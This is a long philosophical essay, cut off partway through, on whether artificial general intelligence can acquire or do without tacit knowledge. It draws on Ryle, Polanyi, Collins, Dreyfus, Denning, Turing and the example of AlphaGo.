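# Can artificial general intelligence be trusted with open questions that depend on tacit knowledge?

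## What is tacit knowledge, and which open questions depend on it?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in skilled action or judgement but cannot fully put into words. For example, a cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how. Explicit knowledge is knowledge expressed in words, formulas or rules that another person or a machine can use, such as a train timetable or a textbook proof.

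Much research seems to depend on tacit knowledge. Scientists speak of having a feel for an experiment or a nose for a promising idea, but can seldom say what these consist of. This raises a difficulty for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do intellectual work across all or most fields at least as well as skilled people. To answer questions that nobody has answered before, such a system must either acquire this knowledge or manage without it, and the people who receive its answers must decide whether to believe them.

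### Knowing how and knowing that

Most later writing on tacit knowledge starts from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) illustrates it with a chess lesson. A clever player tells a stupid one every rule, maxim and trick she can think of. The pupil memorises them all but may still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. Further maxims about when to use the maxims would leave him with the same difficulty, and Ryle developed this point into a regress argument. He also applied the distinction to science, where reciting the maxims of technique is no substitute for skill in making experiments.

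Ryle accepted that one can always explain, in principle, why a skilled performer tends to succeed, but he claimed that having the explanation is different from having the skill.

Some philosophers now hold that even knowing how to swim is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out this view and the debate over it. One objection is that a learner can know such a fact, because her instructor has pointed at a swimmer and truthfully told her that she could swim like that, and still be unable to swim. Defenders answer that she must grasp the fact in a practical manner. Critics find this notion obscure or suspect that it is just knowing how under another name. One proposal models the practical manner on a computer program, which breaks a task into steps so small that the system can already perform each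 one. The dispute may matter less than it seems to for the question of what machines can do, because both sides agree that the swimmer has something the learner lacks, and that hearing another true sentence may not supply it.

### Polanyi's cyclist

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave tacit knowledge its name and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* with the slogan "we can know more than we can tell". His favourite example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip must steer towards the side on which she is falling. According to *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966), the radius r of the curve should be proportional to v²/α, where v is her speed and α is the angle of imbalance.

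A cyclist riding at speed v in a circle of radius r accelerates towards the centre at v²/r. A rider leaning at angle α is balanced when that acceleration equals g tan α, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For small angles in radians, tan α is close to α, so r is about v²/(gα). At 5 metres per second with a lean of 0.1 radians (a little under six degrees), the rider needs a curve with a radius of about 25 metres to stay balanced. At twice the speed and the same lean, the radius is four times as large. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off.

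Polanyi's explanation relies on a distinction between two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the road, and Polanyi called her awareness of it focal. He called her awareness of the handlebars and her own muscles subsidiary, because it helps her attend to the road without being what she attends to. If she switches her attention to her muscles, she rides worse, much as a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself. Polanyi found the same structure in recognising a face among a million others, in reading an X-ray of the lungs, which medical students struggle for weeks to learn, and in scientific discovery. He wrote that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry.

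Polanyi also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not say which syllables they were. Another psychologist, Eriksen, challenged the result in 1956 and accepted it in 1960. So people can learn to tell things apart without knowing which cues they use. But learning to distinguish nonsense syllables is very different from making discoveries in physics, and Polanyi said he would not have relied so heavily on the experiment without richer evidence from the psychology of perception.

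*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical study of the concept, observes that "cannot tell" could mean either that the knower cannot say everything at one time or that nobody could ever say it. Polanyi held the first, weaker view about bodily skills. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) accepted that motion studies might reveal how people stay upright on a bicycle, and insisted only that people can ride without having found out. He also noted that once someone had identified the signs that subjects in such shock experiments relied on, anyone could observe them.

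He also made the more ambitious claim that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. Even explicit knowledge depends on it, because someone who has memorised a driving manual must still connect its words with pedals and traffic, and no further manual can make all of those connections. Teaching only partly gets round this problem. The teacher gives hints and examples, and the pupil discovers by his own effort what the teacher could not tell him.

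The term has since spread well beyond philosophy. LessWrong's *Tacit Knowledge*, a wiki entry on a forum about reasoning and AI, gives the abilities to create great art and to assess a startup as examples. Neither much resembles balancing on a bicycle, so it is unclear whether one term should cover all three.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins, who began by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, thinks artificial general intelligence should not be trusted with open questions that depend on tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he sorts such knowledge by what prevents people from putting it into words.

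Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid only because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. For example, a grandmother's recipe fails in her grandson's kitchen because she never thought to mention that her oven runs hot. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is what a person can learn only by living and talking within a social group. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, gives the rules of language as an example. Collins treats cycling as a mixture of somatic and collective knowledge: staying upright is somatic, but riding in traffic is partly collective, because a cyclist has to sense when a driver will give way and how much pushing in the locals tolerate.

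Most real skills combine different kinds of tacit knowledge. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but deciding how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still count as good bread depends on what the people who eat it accept.

This classification gives a reason to expect that a machine might gain one kind of tacit knowledge and not another. To gain relational knowledge, a machine needs someone to write down the missing detail or answer its question. Somatic knowledge is hard for people to state and use because of how human bodies and brains work. No person can calculate Polanyi's formula fast enough to ride a bicycle by it, but Collins suggests that a robot with quicker reactions might. Collective knowledge is the hardest of the three. Collins holds that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", by which he means that small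 steps from present understanding will not be enough. He adds that he is not making a prophecy, and that some genius may explain the social tomorrow.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that the account of the somatic kind confuses a task with someone's knowledge of the task. If a robot rides a bicycle by formula, its success shows something about bicycles, but the human rider's knowledge is as tacit as before. The objection seems right, and it implies that a machine may do what a skilled person does without having that person's knowledge. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that, on Collins's account, the barrier to writing tacit knowledge down is one of quantity, which better recording tools and faster computers would eventually overcome. The paper holds instead that the barrier is structural, so no amount of effort would get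 the knowledge written down. Even if that is correct, it rules out only writing the knowledge down. People use example and practice to pass on skills that nobody can write down, and the question is whether machines can learn in some similar way.

### How a language model learns

The present debate centres on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units with adjustable connections. Its developers first train it to predict text, then usually train it further on feedback and on tasks.

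In the first stage, the network receives a passage of text and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections so that the one that did come next would have been more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. In the next stage, developers often use the same procedure on examples of behaviour they want, such as good answers to questions, worked solutions and records of someone working through a task step by step. In training by reward, the model instead produces its own attempts, and a person, another model or an automatic test scores them. The program then adjusts the connections so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A system trained this way can improve beyond the examples it started from. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence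 needs sociology of knowledge*, describes how a network can become unbeatable at chess within a day or two by playing millions of games against itself and learning which moves lead to victory.

Nobody writes down the rules of the skill at any stage. The builders of expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s, by contrast, interviewed human experts and turned their answers into program code. Polanyi's slogan identified a serious problem for those systems, since an interviewer cannot code what an expert cannot tell. It has less force against a system that learns from examples and scores. Collins, a critic of AI for decades, accepts that neural networks come much closer to human socialisation than the older programs did. He still sees a gap, because a child absorbs language and a moral sense together by growing up among people, while a model learns from the internet and has its behaviour corrected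 afterwards.

Some critics think the gap is permanent. In *LLMs and practical knowledge*, the philosopher Barry Smith (2024) defines AGI as the capacity to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can. He counts resolving a dispute and managing a company among such tasks, and believes no machine will ever have this capacity. Part of his case rests on Polanyi. He also objects to the definition in OpenAI's charter, under which AGI would outperform humans at most economically valuable work, because he thinks it leaves out the practical knowledge in physical work. If AGI is defined by intellectual tasks, a system could qualify without being able to ride a bicycle, so a lack of somatic knowledge matters only where an answer depends on it.

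### What would settle an open question

Whether and at what point an answer depends on tacit knowledge varies with what would settle the question. A proof would settle some questions, and other people or a computer program can check it line by line. Others require an experiment, which may take months and give an ambiguous result. Still others can't be settled by proof or experiment, and people can offer only their judgement.

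| What would settle it | Open question | Where tacit knowledge enters |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that can be checked | If a computer can check solutions to a problem quickly, can it always find them quickly too (P versus NP)? | Sensing which line of attack is worth years of work |
| A proof that can be checked | The problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that remain unsolved | Judging which are within reach and which would teach something |
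| A slow and noisy experiment | What would stop Alzheimer's disease from getting worse? | Choosing what to test; telling a useless drug from a badly run trial |
| A slow and noisy experiment | Would a surprising result in cell biology hold up in another laboratory? | Handling cells and instruments; details that the published method omits |
| Judgement alone | How strict should a lockdown be in the next epidemic? | Foreseeing what people will put up with; weighing unlike harms |
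| Judgement alone | How much should people give up for generations not yet born? | Seeing which considerations matter, and how much |

Mathematicians use tacit knowledge before a proof exists. Polanyi wrote that science has no firm rules for finding a good idea, nor for verifying or refuting a proposed solution. The second claim is false for proofs in a formal language. A proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, will accept or reject such a proof whoever or whatever wrote it. It cannot determine whether the theorem was worth proving, or whether the formal statement captures what mathematicians meant by the question.

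Experimenters need tacit knowledge to do their work, including skilled hands and eyes and what the economist W. Brian Arthur calls deep craft. *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, by Georgescu and Narayanamurti, quotes his account of deep craft, which includes knowing what is likely to work, what to ignore and "whom to talk to down the corridor". Taste in choosing hypotheses is also tacit, and it affects how far anyone should believe the results. Suppose that a laboratory tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with a method that detects 80 per cent of true effects and wrongly reports an effect in 5 per cent of the other cases. It will get 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 36 per cent of its positive findings are wrong. If a laboratory with better taste uses the same method on 1,000 hypotheses, half of which are true, it will get 400 true positives and 25 false ones, so only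 about 6 per cent of its positive findings are wrong.

Answering a question that only judgement can settle takes tacit knowledge, and so does assessing the answer. Facts are still relevant to such questions. For example, a study of how a virus spreads can help in deciding how strict a lockdown should be, but people who agree about the virus can still disagree about the lockdown.

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) sort the sciences differently, by how far the experts in a field agree. At one end is "hypernormal" science, such as molecular biology, where researchers share their assumptions and procedures so fully by the end of a PhD that progress means solving large numbers of set puzzles. Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines should not contribute to this work. At the other end are sciences bound up with policy, such as the science of lockdowns,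 where disputes are never settled and they find it very hard to see what computers could add. The two ways of sorting agree about lockdowns but differ on molecular biology, because experts there may agree about everything and still have to wait months for the cells to grow.

It matters whether good records or reliable checking better predicts where AI will succeed. Georgescu and Narayanamurti think AI without tacit knowledge will struggle to make discoveries. They treat mathematics as an apparent exception, and attribute AI's success there partly to mathematics being among the most formalised and best documented disciplines. Another explanation is that mathematical results can be checked easily and reliably, so a system can make a thousand bad attempts and keep the good one. Because mathematics has both advantages, success there cannot show which one was responsible. A field with sparse records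 and reliable checking would be a better test.

### Acquiring it, doing without it, and telling whether the answer is right

Arguments about machines and tacit knowledge tend to conflate three questions that have separate answers. The first is whether a machine can acquire the tacit knowledge itself by learning from data or experience. The second is whether it can reach the same answers another way, such as by search, calculation or explicit proof. The third is whether anyone could tell if its answer is right, however the machine reached it.

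A robot's builders could let it practise riding a bicycle, with a reward for staying upright, until it steers well using connection strengths that nobody can read as rules. That would be acquisition, or something close to it. They could instead program in Polanyi's formula and rely on fast sensors and motors, which would be substitution. In both cases, anyone watching can tell whether the robot has succeeded, because it falls over if it fails. Advice about a lockdown is harder to judge, because the government that takes it never sees what would have happened had it done something else.

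Smith treats these questions as one. He holds that science depends on personal judgement that no one can turn into rules, and concludes that AI models will fail at scientific work because of the features Polanyi identified. That follows only if machines cannot learn such judgement without rules and cannot make the same discoveries another way. Georgescu and Narayanamurti think that AI could absorb tacit knowledge by taking part in laboratory life, but they too move quickly from what models lack to what models cannot discover.

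Some of the disagreement about acquisition is about words. Collins says machines and animals can do things, but we should not say they have knowledge, because they do not share our social life. Someone who uses the word this way will deny that even a perfect robot cyclist knows how to ride, but that does not affect whether the robot stays upright or whether a mathematician should accept a machine's proof.

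Trust here means reliance justified by evidence of competence and honesty. A system is competent on a kind of question if it usually gets such questions right, and honest if it reports what it has found, including its failures and doubts. Each is of limited use without the other, because an honest system can still be wrong, and a competent one that slants its answers is dangerous when nobody can detect the slant. People also rely on machines without such evidence, out of habit or because the answer is well written. When Collins asked an early version of ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had the wrong title and date, one apparently did not exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people. Nothing in the format would have made a reader unfamiliar with his work suspicious.

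A good checker reduces how much trust people need. Someone who runs a formal proof through a proof checker relies on the checker and on whoever wrote the formal statement, but doesn't need the prover to be honest. Without a checker, people have to judge the source, as they constantly do with one another. Smith counts a scientist's sense of whose results to believe among the judgements that come from experience and that nobody has managed to reduce to rules. People deciding whether to believe a machine will draw on their own tacit knowledge, which they built up by dealing with other people.

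## Why might a machine be unable to have tacit knowledge?

A short argument leads from the existence of tacit knowledge to the conclusion that machines will never match human experts:

1. Expert judgement rests on knowledge that nobody can state.
2. Nobody can put into a machine what nobody can state.
3. Therefore no machine can have expert judgement.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Philosophers have mostly debated the premise about experts. The premise about machines long seemed too obvious to need defending, because programmers had to write out nearly everything a computer did.

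### Ryle's regress

Ryle argued against the view that acting intelligently means consulting a rule or a fact and then acting on it. Suppose a chess player consults the maxim that knights belong near the centre. She can do this well or badly, since the maxim may be irrelevant to the position in front of her. If doing anything well requires consulting a rule first, she needs a second rule for choosing and applying the maxim, a third for applying the second, and so on without end, so she could never make a move. Some intelligent action must therefore happen without consulting rules.

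Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who defend the view that know-how is knowledge of facts, reply that the regress never starts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, they hold that only intentional actions draw on know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips does not. Similarly, a driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red, but she does not intentionally call that fact to mind, so she needs no further know-how to do so.

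Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, thinks replies of this kind miss Ryle's target. He had in mind operations such as calculating or following a recipe, which people have to learn and often get wrong. Anyone who replaces these with a hidden mental state that becomes active by itself must still explain why it does so in the right cases. She seems right that this stops the regress without explaining the intelligence. A driver who braked at every red object would not be driving intelligently, even though she too would be acting on facts that simply came to her.

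Much the same is true of computers. A processor's circuits carry out each instruction directly, without looking up a rule about how to obey rules. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) imagined a machine built to act automatically on any order it classed as well established. If it already held that everything its teacher said was true, and the teacher told it to do its homework, it would start. So the regress is no more of an obstacle for a machine than for a person. Choosing well among the permitted steps is harder, as it was for Ryle's chess pupil. Turing pointed out that a system of logic permits a very large number of steps at each stage, and that a brilliant reasoner differs from a "footling" one in which steps he takes.

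The regress also does not fully support the argument against machines. It shows that skilled people do not work entirely by consulting statements, but not that nobody could state what they do. Ryle accepted that somebody could, in principle, explain a skilled performance.

A medical case comes closer to separating skill from anything a person could report. A man known as HM could not form new memories of facts or events after surgeons removed his hippocampus and nearby parts of his brain to relieve his epilepsy. He still got better over ten trials at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, so his improvement did not come from facts he remembered from one trial to the next. Defenders of the factual view answer that he did need some knowledge of facts, because he could not begin a trial until someone had explained the task to him again.

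Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that know-how is knowledge of facts, an expert may be unable to state it in words alone. Stanley himself gives the example of a punch-drunk boxer who can only act out how he handles left-handed opponents and say that this is the way he does it. On this view, the boxer knows a fact but can express it only by pointing to a performance. One objection is that he acts out only part of his method on any one occasion, so his pointing does not pick out the whole. Another problem is the learner who knows that she could swim like the swimmer in front of her but still cannot swim. *Practical modes of presentation* (Glick, 2015) argues that appealing to a practical way of grasping facts does not solve this problem.

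The boxer is a useful example for thinking about machines, whichever side is right. He can't put any of what he acts out into words, but a camera could record it, over many fights if one is not enough.

### Forty years of common sense

In *Turing's Mistake*, the computer scientist Peter Denning (2026) argues that much of expertise cannot take the form of propositions. He cites as evidence Cyc, an attempt to compile a comprehensive database of common-sense facts, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat led beginning in the 1980s. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the publisher's announcement of Denning's book, reports that Cyc had 25 million entries after 40 years of work. Denning concludes that even this collection did not give expert systems enough background to perform as experts.

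Denning's explanation fits the outcome, but so do others. Perhaps people could state the missing knowledge, but there was too much of it for any team to write down. Or perhaps Cyc's 25 million entries included the right facts, but the software was poor at picking out the few that mattered in a given case. All three explanations are good reasons to stop writing out expertise by hand, but only Denning's implies that nobody could ever state the knowledge.

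In Turing's imitation game, now called the Turing test, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing guessed that a machine would need at most a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well, at least against a blind man. He was producing about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could write a program that size by hand in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded. He thought a faster method was desirable, and proposed building a machine with a simple, childlike program and then teaching it.

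### A body, a childhood and a culture

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that such a machine would still lack what a child has. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him as a consultant in 1964, and a year later he gave it a report called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. The leaders of RAND's AI project called it nonsense and opposed its publication, but when RAND released it, demand was greater than for any other report in the institute's history. Dreyfus expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020) tells this story and defends Dreyfus's conclusion.

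Dreyfus held that computers could not acquire intelligence at all because they have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice. He drew on Heidegger, who had argued that people can have the concept of a hammer or a chair only because they grow up in a culture where they handle such things. A definition of a chair by features such as legs, a seat and a back excludes beanbags and includes some small tables. A child learns what chairs are by climbing on them, falling off, and finding out which ones belong to grandparents, and can then recognise kinds of chair she has never seen.

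Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also argued that people follow explicit rules as beginners but mostly stop doing so as they become experts. An expert asked to explain what she does tends to fall back on the rules of a less skilled performer. If this is right, the builders of expert systems were coding rules that describe how people work before they become experts, which is a worse problem than experts being reluctant to explain themselves.

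In *The Rise of the Machine*, Charles Lowney (2026) recounts Dreyfus's claim that computers could never drive cars, since driving relies on skills that nobody can lay out as explicit instructions. Collins made a similar claim about driving through traffic to a destination, because he regarded it as a social skill. Self-driving cars now do this. Both men wrongly assumed that a machine would need explicit rules to drive. Lowney does not conclude that either was wrong about the skill itself, which nobody has since managed to write out as a set of rules.

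### The representation problem

Denning's book contains the most recent full statement of the argument. His version applies to computers in general, not only to old-fashioned programs. A computer can work only on data and instructions in a physical form it can recognise and process. Denning argues that tacit knowledge resists any such encoding, and he calls this the representation problem. Tacit knowledge is somewhere in the body, but nobody knows what to measure to read it. Words cannot convey it either, because a word has meaning only against a deep background of tacit knowledge, and writing down the word does not record that background. On this account, making language models larger will not help, because they will have more words but still none of the background.

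He lists five domains of tacit knowledge that he says elude machine learning: common sense, daily interactions with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. His example of a performance skill is a virtuoso violinist who cannot describe to a novice how to play beautifully.

The violinist's skill, however, is already physically encoded in her brain and the rest of her body. Our inability to read this encoding, or write one like it, doesn't show that a machine couldn't acquire its own. Developers need only examples and a measure of success to train a network, and neither requires the violinist to describe anything. Half an hour of her playing, recorded at the standard CD rate, gives about 79 million measurements in each stereo channel, none of which she could have told anyone. A machine can learn from the recording because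 it contains information about what her skill produces, even though it doesn't contain the skill itself.

Denning himself expects neural networks to develop their own tacit knowledge, which people won't be able to read. If they do, machines can have knowledge that nobody stated, and he can claim only that it will differ from ours. He also argues that a robot able to imitate a violinist would still not grasp how she feels when she plays, or how the audience feels when it listens. That may well be true, but the objection is about experience and doesn't settle how well the robot might play.

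His account of context has a similar problem. Whether a remark is sarcastic depends on assumptions from earlier conversations, which depend on conversations before them, in a pattern he calls "endless and fractal". But children learn to recognise sarcasm without tracing this pattern back. They hear enough examples, make mistakes and adjust, so an endless background does not in itself rule out learning.

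Smith defends a related claim with an argument about complex systems, which he says include every organism, every family and the New York Stock Exchange. An AI model learns from data about how a system has behaved, and he argues that no such data can be representative of how a complex system will behave in future. But he says the same of every conversation between people, and language models now hold long conversations on subjects their developers never anticipated. The argument would also count against people, since doctors and diplomats learn from small, unrepresentative samples of a changing world too, and often manage well enough.

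### Turing's reply

Turing answered an early relative of these arguments, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. It starts from the claim that nobody can write a set of rules for what a person should do in every circumstance. There might be a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but it would not cover a fault that makes both appear together. A person may decide that it is safest to stop, and that decision may cause further difficulty later. Turing agreed that no complete set of rules can be written. He objected to the inference that, because a man with a definite set of rules for his life would be no better than a machine and there are no such rules, men cannot be machines.

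The inference is invalid, just as it would be invalid to argue that all whales are mammals and a dog is not a whale, so a dog is not a mammal. Turing suspected that people missed the mistake because they confused two kinds of rule. A rule of conduct is a precept that someone can be conscious of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. A law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to a body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A machine must obey laws of behaviour but need not have any rules of conduct, so people's lack of a complete set of rules of conduct does not show that they are not machines.

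Observers also cannot easily show that behaviour follows no laws. Turing had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. The program followed fixed rules, but an observer might have failed to find them.

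Turing's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a machine cannot, in principle, have a skill without being given rules for it. A neural network does fixed arithmetic at every step, but no line of its program has to specify what makes a face look sad or a sentence sound rude. Turing did not show that a machine could acquire such skills, however, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He had taught one simple machine "a few things" by reward and punishment, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a success.

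Turing foresaw that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. Denning thinks Turing set AI on the wrong path by assuming that intelligence could exist without a body. Turing did not worry much about legs and eyes, but he thought it worth trying to give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them.

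### Skill that nobody stated

The board game Go provides a clear counterexample to the claim that a machine can't be given knowledge that nobody can state. Strong players often judge a position by intuition and can say little more than that it has "good shape". AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, first trained on 150,000 games between competent players and then improved by playing earlier versions of itself. In 2016 it defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and nobody at DeepMind had to define good shape for it. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated very large numbers of positions and chose the best. It substituted calculation for players' judgement, whereas AlphaGo at least partly acquired that judgement. Even Fjelland, who thinks AGI is impossible in principle, accepts that AlphaGo showed that computers can handle tacit knowledge.

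So the second premise is false as written, because it doesn't distinguish writing knowledge into a machine from having the machine learn it. Only the first requires somebody to state the knowledge. Some philosophers had already been drawing this distinction on other grounds. Spitzer, in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI research should turn from explicit representations to making and using tacit ones, so that a system can represent something that nobody has spelled out. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models meet the philosopher Martin Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge, although Davies himself denied that neural networks could.

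Lowney goes further and treats neural networks as support for Polanyi. He sees the structure of Polanyi's subsidiary and focal awareness in a network, because many inputs combine through hidden layers of units into one output, and nobody can fully explain what the hidden units contribute. He compares the network's training with that of a martial artist who, after months of failing to follow instructions, suddenly finds how to put the power of his hips into a punch. In a later paper, *Polanyi’s Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, Lowney (2026) calls the recent progress of AI a strong validation of Polanyi's insights. This is an odd validation because, by Lowney's own account, Polanyi thought tacit knowledge was what separated people from machines.

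The comparison is also looser than he makes it sound. Many simple devices, such as bathroom scales, combine several inputs into one output, and nobody thinks they have tacit knowledge. The more important similarity is that networks and martial artists both improve through practice, and what they acquire is hard to put into rules. Lowney thinks one difference remains, which is that people dwell in their bodies and experience the meanings they arrive at, while a network, as far as he can see, does not. That difference may matter a great deal to what a machine is. To show that it also limits which questions a machine can answer, one would have to find a question whose answer depends on the experience itself rather than on anything a person learned from it.

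### Being in the world

Fjelland concedes that AlphaGo can handle some tacit knowledge, but he defends Dreyfus with a different argument. He says the tacit knowledge that a computer can handle belongs to an idealised world of science, in which everything relevant has already been turned into numbers. People live in a different world, where they grow up, belong to a culture and act. Computers are not in that world, so he concludes that they will never acquire human-like intelligence.

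Some of his evidence is now outdated. He asked a chatbot called Mitsuku whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. It called the question dumb but could not explain why, though he said any child could. Mitsuku worked largely from patterns and replies that its author had written by hand, so its failure showed little about neural networks even then. Current language models explain such things easily.

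Fjelland's argument about causes is better. He describes a network that a university team trained to tell wolves from huskies. It reached 90 per cent accuracy by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. A correlation may come from a causal link, but we often cannot tell from the data alone whether there is one, or which way it runs. Fjelland writes the usual condition for a cause that doesn't always produce its effect as P(E|C) > P(E|not-C), meaning that the effect is more probable with the cause than without it.

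One event can make another more probable without causing it. In an invented example, a barometer reads low on 30 of 100 days, and storms follow on 24 of those 30. Storms follow on 7 of the other 70 days. The chance of a storm is therefore 80 per cent after a low reading and 10 per cent otherwise, so the low reading meets the condition that a cause makes its effect more probable. But if someone forces the needle down every morning, storms will still come on about 31 days in 100, as they did before. Finding this out by experiment requires someone to move the needle. Fjelland argues that computers cannot handle causes because they cannot intervene in the world, and that they cannot intervene because they have no bodies.

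AlphaGo is an exception within the game of Go, since it learned what follows from a move by making it and playing on. A program that changes a line of computer code and runs the code again is also intervening. And people often learn about causes without intervening. One of Fjelland's own examples is the physician John Snow, who studied cholera in London around 1850. Households whose water company drew from a polluted stretch of the Thames suffered 315 deaths per 10,000, against 37 per 10,000 for those supplied by another company. Snow had not assigned anyone to either company. Fjelland also cites smoking. Nobody was willing to run a trial lasting decades, so investigators compared people who had lung cancer with people who did not.

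Doctors learn most of what they know about causes by reading about other people's experiments and comparisons, and a language model can read about them too. Reading helps less with open questions. If nobody has yet done the relevant experiment or comparison, there is no result to read about, and any reader, human or machine, can only guess from related cases.

Fjelland also borrows a story from the writer Theodore Roszak to show that understanding people requires knowing their world. A skilled psychiatrist listens patiently to a full waiting room of people with terrors, nightmares and thoughts of suicide, and they all keep getting worse. Then we learn that his office is in Buchenwald and that the patients are prisoners in the concentration camp. The story does show what Fjelland intends, but it misleads human readers only until one sentence gives them the missing fact, and the same sentence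 would give a machine that fact. The fact might not be enough for either to understand the prisoners, and Fjelland says that few people can put themselves in a prisoner's place.

### The argument that survives

If what people know by being in the world can reach a machine by other routes, the argument has to be about whether it does. A version that takes account of AlphaGo would run as follows:

1. Some expert judgement depends on information that people get by having bodies, acting on the world and seeing what comes of it.
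2. A machine can acquire that judgement only if the same information, or an adequate substitute for it, reaches the machine.
3. For some questions, neither reaches it.
4. Therefore, on those questions, the machine will lack the expert's judgement and will need some other way to the answer.

This argument is weaker than the one Dreyfus and Denning wanted, because it sets no permanent limit. Engineers can add a camera or a robot arm, and the third premise may hold for one question and fail for another. The argument also keeps much of what was plausible in their examples. The body that Dreyfus thought essential is one source of information, and the company of other experts is another. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists decide which papers to ignore largely based on conversations within closed groups, which a language model does not have access to.

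Turing thought that a pupil could learn without much of the usual bodily experience. He cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, as proof that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. But Keller still had touch, hunger, and a teacher who could hold her hand under running water. Her case shows that a mind can develop without sight and hearing, but not whether one could develop without any senses.

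He also noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so singling out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576) takes at least 20 verdicts, even if each test halves the remaining possibilities. A program that plays Go against itself can collect 20 verdicts very quickly, but 20 six-month experiments take ten years if the choice of each depends on the result of the one before.

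Turing's remedy was to add "unemotional" channels, by which he meant language, so that the teacher could give explanations as well as rewards. A model that has read a field's literature benefits from this, because earlier researchers have already ruled out many of the million possibilities. A person at a laboratory bench has a further advantage, because when her experiment fails, she may have noticed that the liquid turned cloudy an hour too early or that the tube was warm. A machine that receives only the final result learns that the experiment failed but misses these details.

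## Is a field's know-how held by its community rather than its texts?

A researcher who sees a liquid turn cloudy too early will probably mention it to a colleague long before she writes it down, if she ever does. Collins thinks much of science depends on talk of this kind. In his view, expert knowledge belongs to groups, and individuals acquire it by spending time in them.

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Collins uses language as his model for how a community holds knowledge. He argues that nobody spoke English before there were groups of English speakers, and that no individual controls how it develops. A person who joins a group absorbs its knowledge much as a thermometer takes on the temperature of its surroundings. These groups are nested, and people learn by taking part at every level. Nearly everyone in a society picks up its language and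 moral sense, far fewer people learn physics, and a few of those go on to specialise in an area such as detecting gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding black holes send out.

According to Collins and Thorne, new scientific ideas begin in small, closed groups of specialists who communicate mostly by talking, which includes emailing people they already know. Most new ideas are useless, and most get no further. Those that survive move into preprints, journals and eventually textbooks, becoming more explicit along the way, though never completely so. Anyone who relies on published texts therefore learns of new ideas late, and may never learn why experts dropped the others. This is a particular handicap with open questions, because experts are still talking about them.

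### A capacitor in the wrong place

Early in his career, Collins studied the builders of the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide) laser. It fires when a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, sends a high-voltage pulse through the gas. Collins and Thorne describe how scientists working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor, which was about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and their lasers did not work. People who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser tended to copy its setup, mounting the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the top electrode, and their lasers had a chance of working.

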